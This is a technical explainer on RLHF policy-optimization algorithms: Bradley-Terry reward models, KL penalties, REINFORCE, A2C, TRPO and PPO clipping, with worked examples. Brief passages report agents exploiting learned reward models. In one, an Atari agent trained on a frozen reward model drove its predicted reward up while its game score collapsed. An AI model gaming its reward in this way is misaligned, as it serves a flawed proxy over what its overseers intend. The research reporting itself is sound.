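# Policy-optimization algorithms in RLHF, from A2C and TRPO to PPO, REINFORCE variants and direct preference methods

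## Text generation as a reinforcement-learning problem

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on a score that approximates human judgment. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual pipeline in three stages. First, a pretrained model learns to imitate human-written responses. People then compare the model's outputs, and a second network learns to predict which ones they prefer. Finally, an optimization algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to raise the scores that the second network gives its outputs. Developers now use the same algorithms to train reasoning models, but the score comes from a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs code against tests.

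The algorithms for the last stage of RLHF, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) and direct preference optimization (DPO), share most of their mathematics, and the shared part fits in a few pages.

### Policies, responses and rewards

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In reinforcement learning a rule that assigns probabilities to actions is a *policy*, so in RLHF the policy is the language model in training. The symbol for it is $\pi_\theta$, with $\theta$ for the parameters. For a prompt $x$ the policy draws one token after another until it draws an end marker, and the full sequence $y=(y_1,\dots,y_T)$ is the *response*. Its probability is a product over tokens:

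$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

The *reward* $r(x,y)$ is one number for the finished response. It is called a verifiable reward when a rule can compute it, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. No such rule exists for helpfulness or style, so people have to judge them. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that people had trouble giving consistent absolute scores. They instead asked people to choose the best of four responses and trained a *reward model* on the choices.

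Going from choices to scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which puts the probability that a person prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ at

$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the observed human choices as probable as possible. The reward model is usually a pretrained language model with a single numerical output in place of its next-token layer.

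*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) collects several separate arguments that lead to this formula, and shows that under plausible constraints it is the simplest model of pairwise comparison by an explicit measure of simplicity. That simplicity is also a limitation, because the formula reduces quality to one number per response and, in its basic form, assumes that all raters have the same preferences. Liu and colleagues count this assumption among the main statistical weaknesses of RLHF. The formula also depends only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt fits the human choices equally well, and the zero point of a reward model is therefore arbitrary.

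### The KL penalty

A reward model is trustworthy only on text similar to what the raters compared. A policy that trains hard against it can drift to responses that score well and read badly. The standard precaution is to keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, the *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and to charge the policy for moving away from it:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

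KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over responses from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and $\beta$ sets the price. Since the divergence is already an average over the policy's own responses, Ziegler and colleagues folded it into the reward of each one:

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

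The KL penalty subtracts $0.69\beta$ from the reward for a response that the policy is twice as likely to write as the reference model, and adds the same amount for one that it is half as likely to write. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, the penalty kept the policy where the reward model is valid and also acted as a bonus for varied output. In the paper's style tasks, raters judged style, while the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic.

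This objective has a closed-form optimum, which is the starting point of DPO, but computing it directly would require a sum over all possible responses. When rewards are verifiable, researchers often reduce or drop the penalty. Lambert explains in *Lecture 3* of his RLHF course that a checked answer leaves the policy less to exploit than a learned score does. *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* (2025), a paper on reasoning training, sets $\beta=0$.

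### One action or many

*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) sets out the two ways to define an action in text generation. If each token is an action, generation is a Markov decision process, the standard model of a sequence of decisions. If the whole response is one action, generation is a contextual bandit, with one decision and one reward per prompt.

| | Each token is an action | The response is one action |
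|---|---|---|
| State | Prompt plus the tokens so far | Prompt |
| Action | Next token | Complete response |
| Decisions per response | $T$ | 1 |
| Reward | 0 until the last token, then the score | The score |
| Expected reward to predict | From any partial response | From the prompt alone |

The token view has far fewer possible actions per step than the response view. The model that Ziegler and colleagues trained had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and wrote 24-token continuations in the style tasks, which gives 50,257 possible actions per step in the token view and roughly $10^{113}$ in the response view, where the whole continuation is one action.

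Sources differ on whether RLHF is a bandit problem or a token-level one. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) classifies most classical RLHF, along with DPO, as a bandit problem. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives PPO as the standard example of the token-level view. Both views are defensible because the objective scores whole responses, while PPO assigns credit token by token.

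Papers disagree about whether it is worth trying to divide the credit for a response among its tokens. When the only score comes at the end, every token gets much the same signal, whether it was central to the argument or filler. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) blames this for noisy and unstable training and favors splitting the credit. *SPPO* (2026) instead treats the response as a unit, so the only value left to predict is how solvable the prompt is.

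*SeeUPO* (2026) points out that the bandit view covers only single-turn tasks. A model that interacts with an outside environment over several turns still faces a sequence of decisions, however large each one is. This also affects discounting, which weights later rewards less. Lambert notes that nearly all RLHF code omits discounting because the score belongs to the whole response, but that it may matter again for models that use tools.

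### The policy gradient and REINFORCE

Fix a prompt and leave it out of the notation. The expected reward is $J(\theta)=\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)R(y)$, and for the moment $R$ does not depend on $\theta$. Then

$$\nabla J=\sum_y R(y)\,\nabla\pi_\theta(y)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

The middle step uses the log-derivative identity, $\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi/\pi$, to turn a sum over $10^{113}$ responses into an average. A few samples suffice to estimate that average by scoring each sampled response and weighting the gradient of its log-probability by the score. The reward does not have to be differentiable, so it can come from a network, a unit test or a person. The probability of a response is a product of token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens, which any language-model library can compute.

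Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave this estimator its classic form, REINFORCE:

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,\big(R(y)-b\big)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $b$ is a *baseline*. A response becomes more probable if it scores above $b$ and less probable if it scores below. Williams proved that the average update points along the gradient of expected reward, but he could not prove that the process converges to the best policy. In the simplest two-action case, it always settles on one action, and with some probability that is the worse one. He also found the method slow, especially when a single reward arrives at the end of a long episode, as it does for a language model, because the method spreads the credit evenly over every step.

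### Why a baseline leaves the expected gradient alone

Subtracting $b$ adds the term $-b\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)$ to the estimate. Its average is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]=b\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)\,\frac{\nabla\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}=b\,\nabla\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)=b\,\nabla 1=0$$

The baseline $b$ can depend on the prompt or, in the token view, on the tokens already written, but not on the action the policy is about to sample, because the proof requires factoring $b$ out of the sum. Violating this condition can make the estimate useless. For example, a baseline equal to the sampled response's own reward would remove both the noise and the gradient entirely.

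With a KL penalty, $R$ depends on $\theta$, so the product rule adds a term that the derivation omitted, $\mathbb{E}[\nabla R]=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi_\theta]$. This term is zero by the same identity, so the penalized reward can be treated as a constant.

Now take a policy with only two responses. A has probability 0.25 and reward 1, B has probability 0.75 and reward 0, and the probabilities come from a softmax, which exponentiates one adjustable number per response (its *logit*) and normalizes. The derivative of $\log\pi$ with respect to A's logit is $1-0.25=0.75$ when the sample is A and $-0.25$ when the sample is B. Multiplying by reward minus baseline gives the estimate from a single sample:

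| Baseline | Estimate if A | Estimate if B | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.105 |
| 0.25 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.047 |
| 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.75 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.293 |

In this toy case, three samples in four draw B, which earns no reward, so without a baseline they contribute nothing to the gradient estimate. Subtracting a baseline of 0.25, the expected reward, makes a draw of B count as mild evidence for A. This reduces the variance by a factor of 2.25, as much as drawing 2.25 times as many samples would. The expected reward is the conventional baseline but not the best one, since a baseline of 0.75 removes the variance entirely here. A badly chosen baseline produces more variance than none. Williams conceded that his theory gave no basis for choosing a baseline, though in experiments one that tracked recent rewards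 sped up learning considerably.

The reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so a Bradley–Terry fit could equally well score A at 3 and B at 2. The expected gradient would still be 0.1875, but without a baseline the variance would be 1.42, more than thirteen times the figure in the first row.

### Advantage and critic

The expected reward from a state $s$ under the current policy is its value, $V(s)$. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected reward after taking action $a$ there. The *advantage* is the difference,

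$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

and reward minus baseline is an estimate of it. A *critic* is a network that learns to predict $V$, in the token view for every partial response. Adding a token to a text involves no chance, so when a token brings no reward of its own, its advantage is simply the change in value from before it to after it. With an exact critic, a token that ruins a proof would show up as a drop. Real critics are inexact, and estimates that lean on their forecasts inherit the errors.

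Sutton (1999) observed that REINFORCE learned much more slowly than methods with a learned value function, or critic, and thought a critic was essential for rapid learning. Many later papers on language models dispute this, motivated partly by the memory a critic takes up, since it is usually another large network.

### Old samples and policy entropy

The policy gradient is an average over responses from the current policy. Training on such responses is *on-policy*. After one update the responses in hand come from a slightly older policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and further training on them is *off-policy*. Generating text is expensive, so Lambert gives one to four gradient steps per batch as common practice. The correction is to weight each sample by its *importance ratio*:

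$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[f(y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[\rho(y)\,f(y)\big],\qquad \rho(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}$$

If the toy policy moves A from 0.25 to 0.30, the ratio for A is 1.2, and weighting the old samples by this ratio gives the correct new expected reward, $0.25\times1.2=0.30$. The ratio of a response is the product of its token ratios, so small changes compound in long responses. A thousand token ratios of 1.01 multiply to about 21,000. Various methods therefore bound the ratio, the best known being PPO's clipped objective. The old policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ changes with every batch, unlike the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which stays frozen.

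*Policy entropy* measures how evenly the policy spreads probability over possible next tokens, $H=-\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$, averaged over positions. The toy policy has an entropy of 0.56, against a maximum of 0.69 when both options are equally likely. Low entropy limits learning. The expected gradient on A's logit is $p(1-p)$ times the difference in reward, where $p$ is the probability of A. This factor falls from 0.1875 at $p=0.25$ to 0.0099 at $p=0.01$, where A is just as good but almost never sampled.

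### Where the algorithms differ

Given this common core, most of what separates one algorithm from another comes down to four choices.

- Where the baseline comes from. It can be an average of recent rewards, a critic's prediction, or the scores of other responses to the same prompt.
- What limits the step. Some methods rely on the learning rate alone, others constrain the divergence between the old and new policies or clip the importance ratio.
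- Whether training needs fresh samples. REINFORCE does in principle, PPO reuses each batch a few times, and DPO can learn from a fixed set of comparisons collected in advance.
- Whether there is an explicit reward model. A verifiable reward can replace it, and DPO trains the policy on the human comparisons directly.

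## A2C and TRPO in the first agents trained on human preferences (2015–2018)

Researchers tried RLHF with deep networks on Atari games and simulated robots before Ziegler and colleagues applied it to text in 2019. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used two existing algorithms, advantage actor-critic (A2C) for the games and trust region policy optimization (TRPO) for the robots. Both came from ordinary reinforcement learning, where the environment supplies the reward. Both follow the policy gradient, but A2C relies on a small learning rate to keep its updates safe, while TRPO explicitly limits how far each update can move the policy.

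### A2C

A2C is a simplified form of A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), which Mnih, Badia and colleagues introduced in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) to deal with correlated data. An agent that learns while it plays sees a run of nearly identical situations, and training on them in order is unstable. The deep Q-network (DQN), then the standard Atari agent, stored its past play and trained on random samples of it. Storing past play takes memory and rules out on-policy methods. Mnih and colleagues instead ran 16 copies of a game at once on one machine. The copies are in different situations at any moment, which makes the data varied without storing past play.

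One A2C update goes as follows.

1. Each of $N$ workers plays $n$ steps in its own copy of the environment with the current policy.
2. For every step, the algorithm adds up the rewards received until the worker stopped, plus the critic's prediction for the state in which it stopped:
$$\hat R_t=\gamma^k\,V(s_{t+k})+\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\gamma^j\,r_{t+j}$$
Here $k$ is the number of steps left in the stretch and $\gamma$ is the discount factor.
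3. The estimated advantage is $\hat A_t=\hat R_t-V(s_t)$.
4. One gradient step on the whole batch lowers the loss
$$-\hat A_t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)+c_v\big(\hat R_t-V(s_t)\big)^2-c_e\,H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)$$
5. The workers discard their data and continue with the new parameters.

Suppose $n=5$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the only reward is 1 on the third step, and the critic predicts 2 for the state after the fifth. The return for the first action is $0.99^2\times1+0.99^5\times2=2.88$. If the critic predicted 2.5 for the starting state, the advantage is 0.38 and the update makes the action more probable. The return for the fifth action is $0.99\times2=1.98$, which comes from the critic's prediction. A larger $n$ makes returns depend more on real rewards and less on the critic, but also makes them noisier.

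The last term of the loss is an entropy bonus. Mnih and colleagues found that it improved exploration by discouraging the policy from settling early on one action. The policy and the critic shared every layer except the output, so on Atari the critic added almost no computation. In code, the gradient must not flow through $\hat A_t$ in the first term. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the actor and critic gradients mix if it does, and attributes many failures of actor-critic training to such details of the loss.

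In A3C, each worker applies its own gradient to the shared parameters without waiting for the others, while A2C, the synchronous version, waits for all workers and averages their gradients. According to *Distributional Advantage Actor-Critic* (2018), OpenAI found in tests that A2C outperformed A3C. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Methods in Character Animation* (2022) calls the asynchrony an implementation detail and regards both algorithms as largely of historical value.

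After four days of training on 16 CPU cores, the basic version of A3C reached a mean human-normalized score of 497% across 57 Atari games, compared with 464% for the best DQN variant after eight days on a GPU. A3C's median score was lower, at 117% against 128%, so very high scores in some games account for much of its lead in the mean.

### The improvement bound behind TRPO

The policy gradient gives the direction of an update but not how large it should be. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) derived a limit on the size of each update from a bound on how much it could worsen the policy's performance.

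Let $\eta(\pi)$ be the expected discounted reward of a policy. Their starting point is an identity from Kakade and Langford (2002):

$$\eta(\pi')=\eta(\pi)+\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t A_\pi(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The gain from switching to $\pi'$ is the sum of the advantages of the actions $\pi'$ takes, as measured under the old policy. The expectation runs over states that the new policy will visit, and nobody has data on those yet. The *surrogate objective* replaces them with the states the old policy visits:

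$$L_\pi(\pi')=\eta(\pi)+\sum_s d_\pi(s)\sum_a\pi'(a\mid s)\,A_\pi(s,a)$$

where $d_\pi(s)$ is the discounted number of visits to $s$. At $\pi'=\pi$ the surrogate has the same value and the same gradient as $\eta$, so a small enough step that raises one also raises the other. Schulman and colleagues proved how much the surrogate can mislead for larger steps:

$$\eta(\pi')\ \ge\ L_\pi(\pi')-C\max_s\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi'(\cdot\mid s)\big),\qquad C=\frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

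with $\epsilon$ the largest absolute advantage. One of their two proofs imagines both policies acting on the same random numbers, so that they disagree at any step with probability at most $\alpha$. The surrogate correctly counts the effect of the first disagreement. It errs only when a second one follows, which makes the error proportional to $\alpha^2$, and the KL divergence bounds $\alpha^2$.

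The right-hand side equals $\eta(\pi)$ when the new policy is the same as the old one. A policy that maximizes it is therefore at least as good as the old policy, and repeating the procedure with exact advantages gives a sequence of policies that never gets worse.

The guarantee is far too conservative to use. At $\gamma=0.99$, $C$ is $39{,}600\,\epsilon$, so an update with a maximum divergence of 0.01 has a penalty of $396\,\epsilon$. A lemma in the same proof implies that the surrogate can rise by at most $20\,\epsilon$ in that update. The bound therefore cannot guarantee improvement at 0.01, the limit Schulman and colleagues used in all their experiments.

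TRPO simplifies the theoretical method in three ways to make it practical. It replaces the penalty with a hard limit $\delta$ on the divergence, limits the average divergence over visited states instead of the maximum, and ignores errors in the estimated advantages. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later justified the average limit theoretically by bounding how much one update can worsen the policy, which is weaker than guaranteeing improvement.

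### The TRPO update and its cost

With $\rho_t$ for the importance ratio of an action, each TRPO update solves

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[\rho_t\,\hat A_t\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\big]\le\delta$$

It approximates the objective by its gradient $g$ and the divergence by a quadratic, $\tfrac12\Delta^{\!\top}F\Delta$, for a parameter change $\Delta$. $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the policy's distribution reacts to a change of parameters. The solution of this simpler problem is

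$$\Delta=\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^{\top}F^{-1}g}}\;F^{-1}g$$

and its direction, $F^{-1}g$, is the *natural gradient*. The approximations hold only near the old parameters, so a line search follows. It tests the step on the batch and shrinks it until the surrogate has improved and the measured divergence is within $\delta$. Without the line search, Schulman and colleagues saw occasional large steps that ruined the policy.

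The two-response policy from the previous section shows the effect. Response A has probability 0.25 and a reward 1 higher than the other response's, and only A's logit can change. The gradient and $F$ both equal $0.25\times0.75=0.1875$, so the natural gradient is 1. At a probability of 0.01, the ordinary gradient falls to 0.0099, but the natural gradient is still 1 because $F$ shrinks by the same factor. With $\delta=0.01$ and a probability of 0.25, the formula raises the logit by 0.33, which raises the probability to 0.316. The true divergence of that step is 0.0105, slightly over the limit, so the line search would shorten it.

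The hard limit made a clear difference in simulated locomotion. TRPO solved every task with the same $\delta$, while a natural-gradient method with a tuned but fixed step size did well on two easier tasks but never got the hopping or walking robot to move forward. TRPO's Atari results were less convincing. On Breakout, its two variants scored 11 and 34, against 168 for DQN, and each figure came from a single run.

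Second-order information is hard to compute because $F$ has one entry for every pair of parameters. The largest policy in the 2015 paper had 33,500 parameters, so its $F$ would have 1.1 billion entries. For a model with a billion parameters, $F$ would have $10^{18}$. TRPO avoids building the matrix by using the conjugate gradient method, which finds $F^{-1}g$ from products of $F$ with a vector. Each product takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient. Schulman and colleagues used ten products per update, which would take over 90% of the computation if each used all the data. They used a tenth of the data instead, which reduced the added computation to about that of one gradient.

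They therefore considered the step only slightly more computationally demanding than a plain gradient. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) argues that TRPO remains demanding even with conjugate gradients, because every solver iteration needs another matrix-vector product, the line search adds further evaluations of the policy, and the computation grows with the size of the network and the batch. The disagreement is partly about scale. A few extra passes through 33,500 parameters hardly matter, but in a network with billions of parameters each pass takes substantial computation, and together they yield a single update before TRPO discards the batch. In the hopping task, that batch was a million simulated steps.

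### A reward that moves during training

Christiano and colleagues ran three processes in parallel. The policy acted and learned from a predicted reward. People watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one. A reward predictor, made up of an ensemble of small networks, fitted these choices using the Bradley–Terry formula, with each clip scored by the sum of its predicted rewards.

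The reward predictor changes as new comparisons arrive, so behavior that once earned a high reward may stop earning it. Christiano and colleagues therefore preferred policy-gradient methods, citing earlier success with them on problems where the reward shifts. They did not explain why these methods handle such shifts well. A plausible reason is that A2C and TRPO discard their data after each update, so no outdated rewards stay in the training set, although the critic's predictions still lag behind.

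They kept settings that already worked for ordinary reinforcement learning. For A2C on Atari these were:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Parallel workers | 16 |
| Steps per worker per update | 5 |
| Discount factor | 0.99 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.01 |
| Learning rate | 0.0007, falling linearly to zero at 80 million timesteps |
| Length of run | 50 million timesteps |
| Optimizer | Adam, $\alpha=0.99$, $\epsilon=10^{-5}$ |

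The learning rate was still at three eighths of its starting value when the runs ended. The listed optimizer, Adam, may be wrong, which matters to anyone reproducing the work, because 0.99 is the decay factor that Mnih and colleagues used with RMSProp.

They adjusted only one hyperparameter, TRPO's entropy bonus, which they set to 0.01 on most tasks and 0.001 on a swimming robot. TRPO ordinarily relies on the trust region to preserve exploration. That can fail when the reward changes, because a policy that has narrowed to suit an early version of the reward no longer tries the actions a later version favors. *Compatible Natural Gradient Policy Search* (Pajarinen, Thai and colleagues, 2019) later showed that natural-gradient updates can reduce entropy on the wrong schedule and converge too early even when the reward is fixed.

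Christiano and colleagues also normalized the predicted rewards to zero mean and a constant standard deviation, 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari. Both the scale and the zero point of a learned reward are arbitrary, and without normalization a drift in scale would change the effective learning rate and the weight of the entropy bonus.

### Results with human comparisons

People answered 700 queries per task for the robots and 5,500 per task for the Atari games. Each answer took three to five seconds, so labeling a task took between 30 minutes and 5 hours. The comparisons covered less than 1% of the agents' experience. By the paper's estimate, an Atari run used about $25 of computing, while 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, so further savings on labels would have gained little.

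On the eight robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched those trained on the true reward, though their training was less stable. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, in which a program always chose the clip with the higher true reward, agents did slightly better than with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suspected that the learned reward gave more guidance because it also credited behavior that usually comes before success.

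Atari games were harder: with 3,300 synthetic labels, the agents came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong but never matched it on Breakout and Space Invaders. Human labels usually worked as well as synthetic ones or slightly less well. On Q\*bert, the agent trained on human labels failed to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On Enduro, a racing game, the agent trained on human labels beat A3C trained on the true score. An agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, and the raters rewarded any progress towards doing so. Each result with human labels came from a single run.

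The method also worked for behaviors that had no reward function. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of human time.

In one ablation, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward predictor only on comparisons from the beginning of training. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score, and the rallies repeated the same sequence endlessly. The early clips came from a poor policy, so the predictor had learned only part of what matters in the game. As the policy improved, it reached situations the predictor had never seen. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the policy trains.

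### Preference learning without policy gradients

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, replaced A2C with an agent based on DQN. The agent learns $Q(s,a)$ and usually takes the action with the highest value. It uses no policy gradient and trains off-policy on stored play. Because the reward model changes during training, the agent stores play without rewards and uses the current reward model to score each batch it draws.

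They compared their scores without demonstrations with those of the 2017 agent on six games:

| Game | DQN-based agent, 6,800 labels | A2C agent, 5,500 labels |
|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Breakout | 100 | 20 |
| Enduro | 1,600 | 0 |
| Pong | 19 | 20 |
| Q\*bert | 5,800 | 13,000 |
| Seaquest | 1,000 | 1,200 |

Neither algorithm is better overall, and the reward models and label counts differ too much for a close ranking to be meaningful. Halving the labels even raised the DQN-based agent's Q\*bert score to 7,800. The zero on Enduro is due more to A2C than to preference learning, since Mnih and colleagues' A3C also failed there with the true score. The comparison shows that a learned reward can train two very different kinds of agent.

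Exploration was a bigger obstacle than the choice of algorithm. On Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where rewards are rare, the agent made no progress from preferences alone. Ibarz and colleagues therefore trained it first to imitate an expert's recorded games. Combining demonstrations with preferences beat imitation alone in at least seven of the study's nine games.

Ibarz and colleagues also tested a frozen reward model under more favorable conditions than in the Pong ablation. They took the reward model from a successful run, after it had learned from the full schedule of comparisons, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. On Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed, a clear case of over-optimization. The new agent could exploit flaws in a reward model that had worked well for the original agent. When comparisons continued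 during training, raters could mark down such behavior as it appeared, and the team saw no persistent exploitation of this kind.

### What carried over to language models

Reward normalization carried over to language models almost unchanged. Ibarz and colleagues had found it important for stability, and Ziegler and colleagues also normalized their reward model's scores. The reasons for collecting new comparisons during training apply equally to text, and Ziegler and colleagues did so in some of their runs. Language models still needed to explore, but the KL penalty partly replaced the entropy bonus by favoring varied output.

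The policies of Christiano and colleagues began as random networks, so the first clips showed aimless behavior and there was nothing to preserve. A language model already produces fluent text when RLHF begins, so its first samples are worth comparing, but training can destroy that fluency. The 2017 method did not use a reference model. The imitation stage that Ibarz and colleagues added is closer to the later RLHF pipeline.

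The reward also became much sparser with language models. The Atari and robotics predictors gave a reward at every step, which suits A2C's five-step returns, but a language reward model usually scores only the finished response. If A2C processed a 24-token response in stretches of five, the returns for the first 20 tokens would include no score from the reward model, only the critic's forecasts and any KL penalty. Even so, some early RLHF language models used A2C.

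Episodes also became short when RLHF moved from Atari games to language models. Christiano and colleagues hid the ends of games from their Atari agents, which made play one continuous episode and discounting necessary. A language model's response has an end, so RLHF usually drops discounting by setting $\gamma$ to 1. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the penalty coefficient $C$ in TRPO's 2015 bound grows without limit and the bound becomes vacuous. Later work therefore derives separate bounds for text of finite length.

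## PPO in control tasks (2017–2020)

TRPO makes one update per batch of data and needs the conjugate gradient method to compute it. It also does not work with networks that share layers between policy and critic, or that use dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO) to match TRPO's reliability using ordinary gradients and many gradient steps on each batch. Repeating plain policy-gradient steps on the same data often ruined the policy by changing it too much. PPO therefore changes the objective so that a sample stops contributing to the gradient once the probability of its action has moved far enough in the direction the advantage favors.

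### The clipped objective

With $\rho_t$ for the importance ratio of one action and $\hat A_t$ for its estimated advantage, PPO maximizes

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big]$$

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the interval with the nearest endpoint. At the usual $\epsilon=0.2$ the interval runs from 0.8 to 1.2. For advantages of 1 and −1 the cases are:

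| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Effect on the action's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Raises it |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | Raises it |
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None, zero gradient |
| −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None, zero gradient |
| −1 | 0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | Lowers it |
| −1 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | Lowers it |

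When the probability ratio $\rho_t$ is inside the clipping interval or the unclipped term is smaller, the sample's gradient is $\rho_t\hat A_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$. Otherwise the minimum is the clipped term, such as $1.2\hat A_t$, which does not depend on $\theta$, so the gradient is zero.

The minimum matters when the policy has moved the wrong way. Because all samples share the same parameters, updates for other samples can push the ratio of a good action down to, say, 0.7. Clipping alone would leave that sample with no gradient to correct the change. Taking the minimum keeps the gradient, which pulls the ratio back up.

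Schulman and colleagues describe the clipped objective as a pessimistic bound. It is a lower bound on TRPO's surrogate objective, not on the policy's performance. *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) points out that the argument for guaranteed improvement no longer applies without a KL term.

### Why clipping does not enforce a trust region

Clipping stops a sample from pushing the policy further, but other samples can still move it. In the earlier example with two responses, A has probability 0.25 and reward 1, and B has probability 0.75 and reward 0. With a baseline of 0.25, the advantages are 0.75 for A and −0.25 for B. Samples of A stop contributing once A's probability passes 0.30. Samples of B keep lowering B's probability until it reaches 0.60, where its ratio is 0.8. By then A has a probability of 0.40 and a ratio of 1.6, far outside the clipping interval of 0.8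 to 1.2. The KL divergence from the old policy is 0.050, five times the limit in TRPO's original experiments.

Large gradient steps can also move the probability ratio outside the clipping interval. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, point out that every ratio starts at 1, so the first step on a batch is the same as it would be without clipping. Its size depends on the learning rate and the steepness of the objective. If a sample's ratio overshoots the interval in the favored direction, its own term then has zero gradient and does not move the ratio back. Engstrom and colleagues suspected that this dependence on the optimizer is one reason PPO is sensitive to the learning rate.

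They also measured the effect on a simulated humanoid robot. The largest ratio in the batch consistently exceeded $1+\epsilon$, though with well-tuned settings the average KL divergence stayed within the limit they had set for TRPO. How the divergence changed during training depended on code outside the clipping rule. In a stripped-down PPO it tended to rise throughout, while in the standard implementation it peaked halfway and then fell. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises tracking the KL divergence during training because destructive updates can happen even with clipping.

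### The KL-penalty variant

The 2017 paper also proposed a version of PPO that replaces clipping with a penalty:

$$L^{\text{KL}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_t\big[\rho_t\hat A_t-\beta_{\text{old}}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\big]$$

This penalty measures how far the policy has moved from $\pi_{\text{old}}$, whereas the RLHF penalty uses the reference model, and a training run can use both penalties. No single $\beta_{\text{old}}$ suits every task, so the adaptive version sets a target divergence. After each batch, it halves $\beta_{\text{old}}$ if the measured divergence is below the target divided by 1.5 and doubles it if the divergence is above 1.5 times the target.

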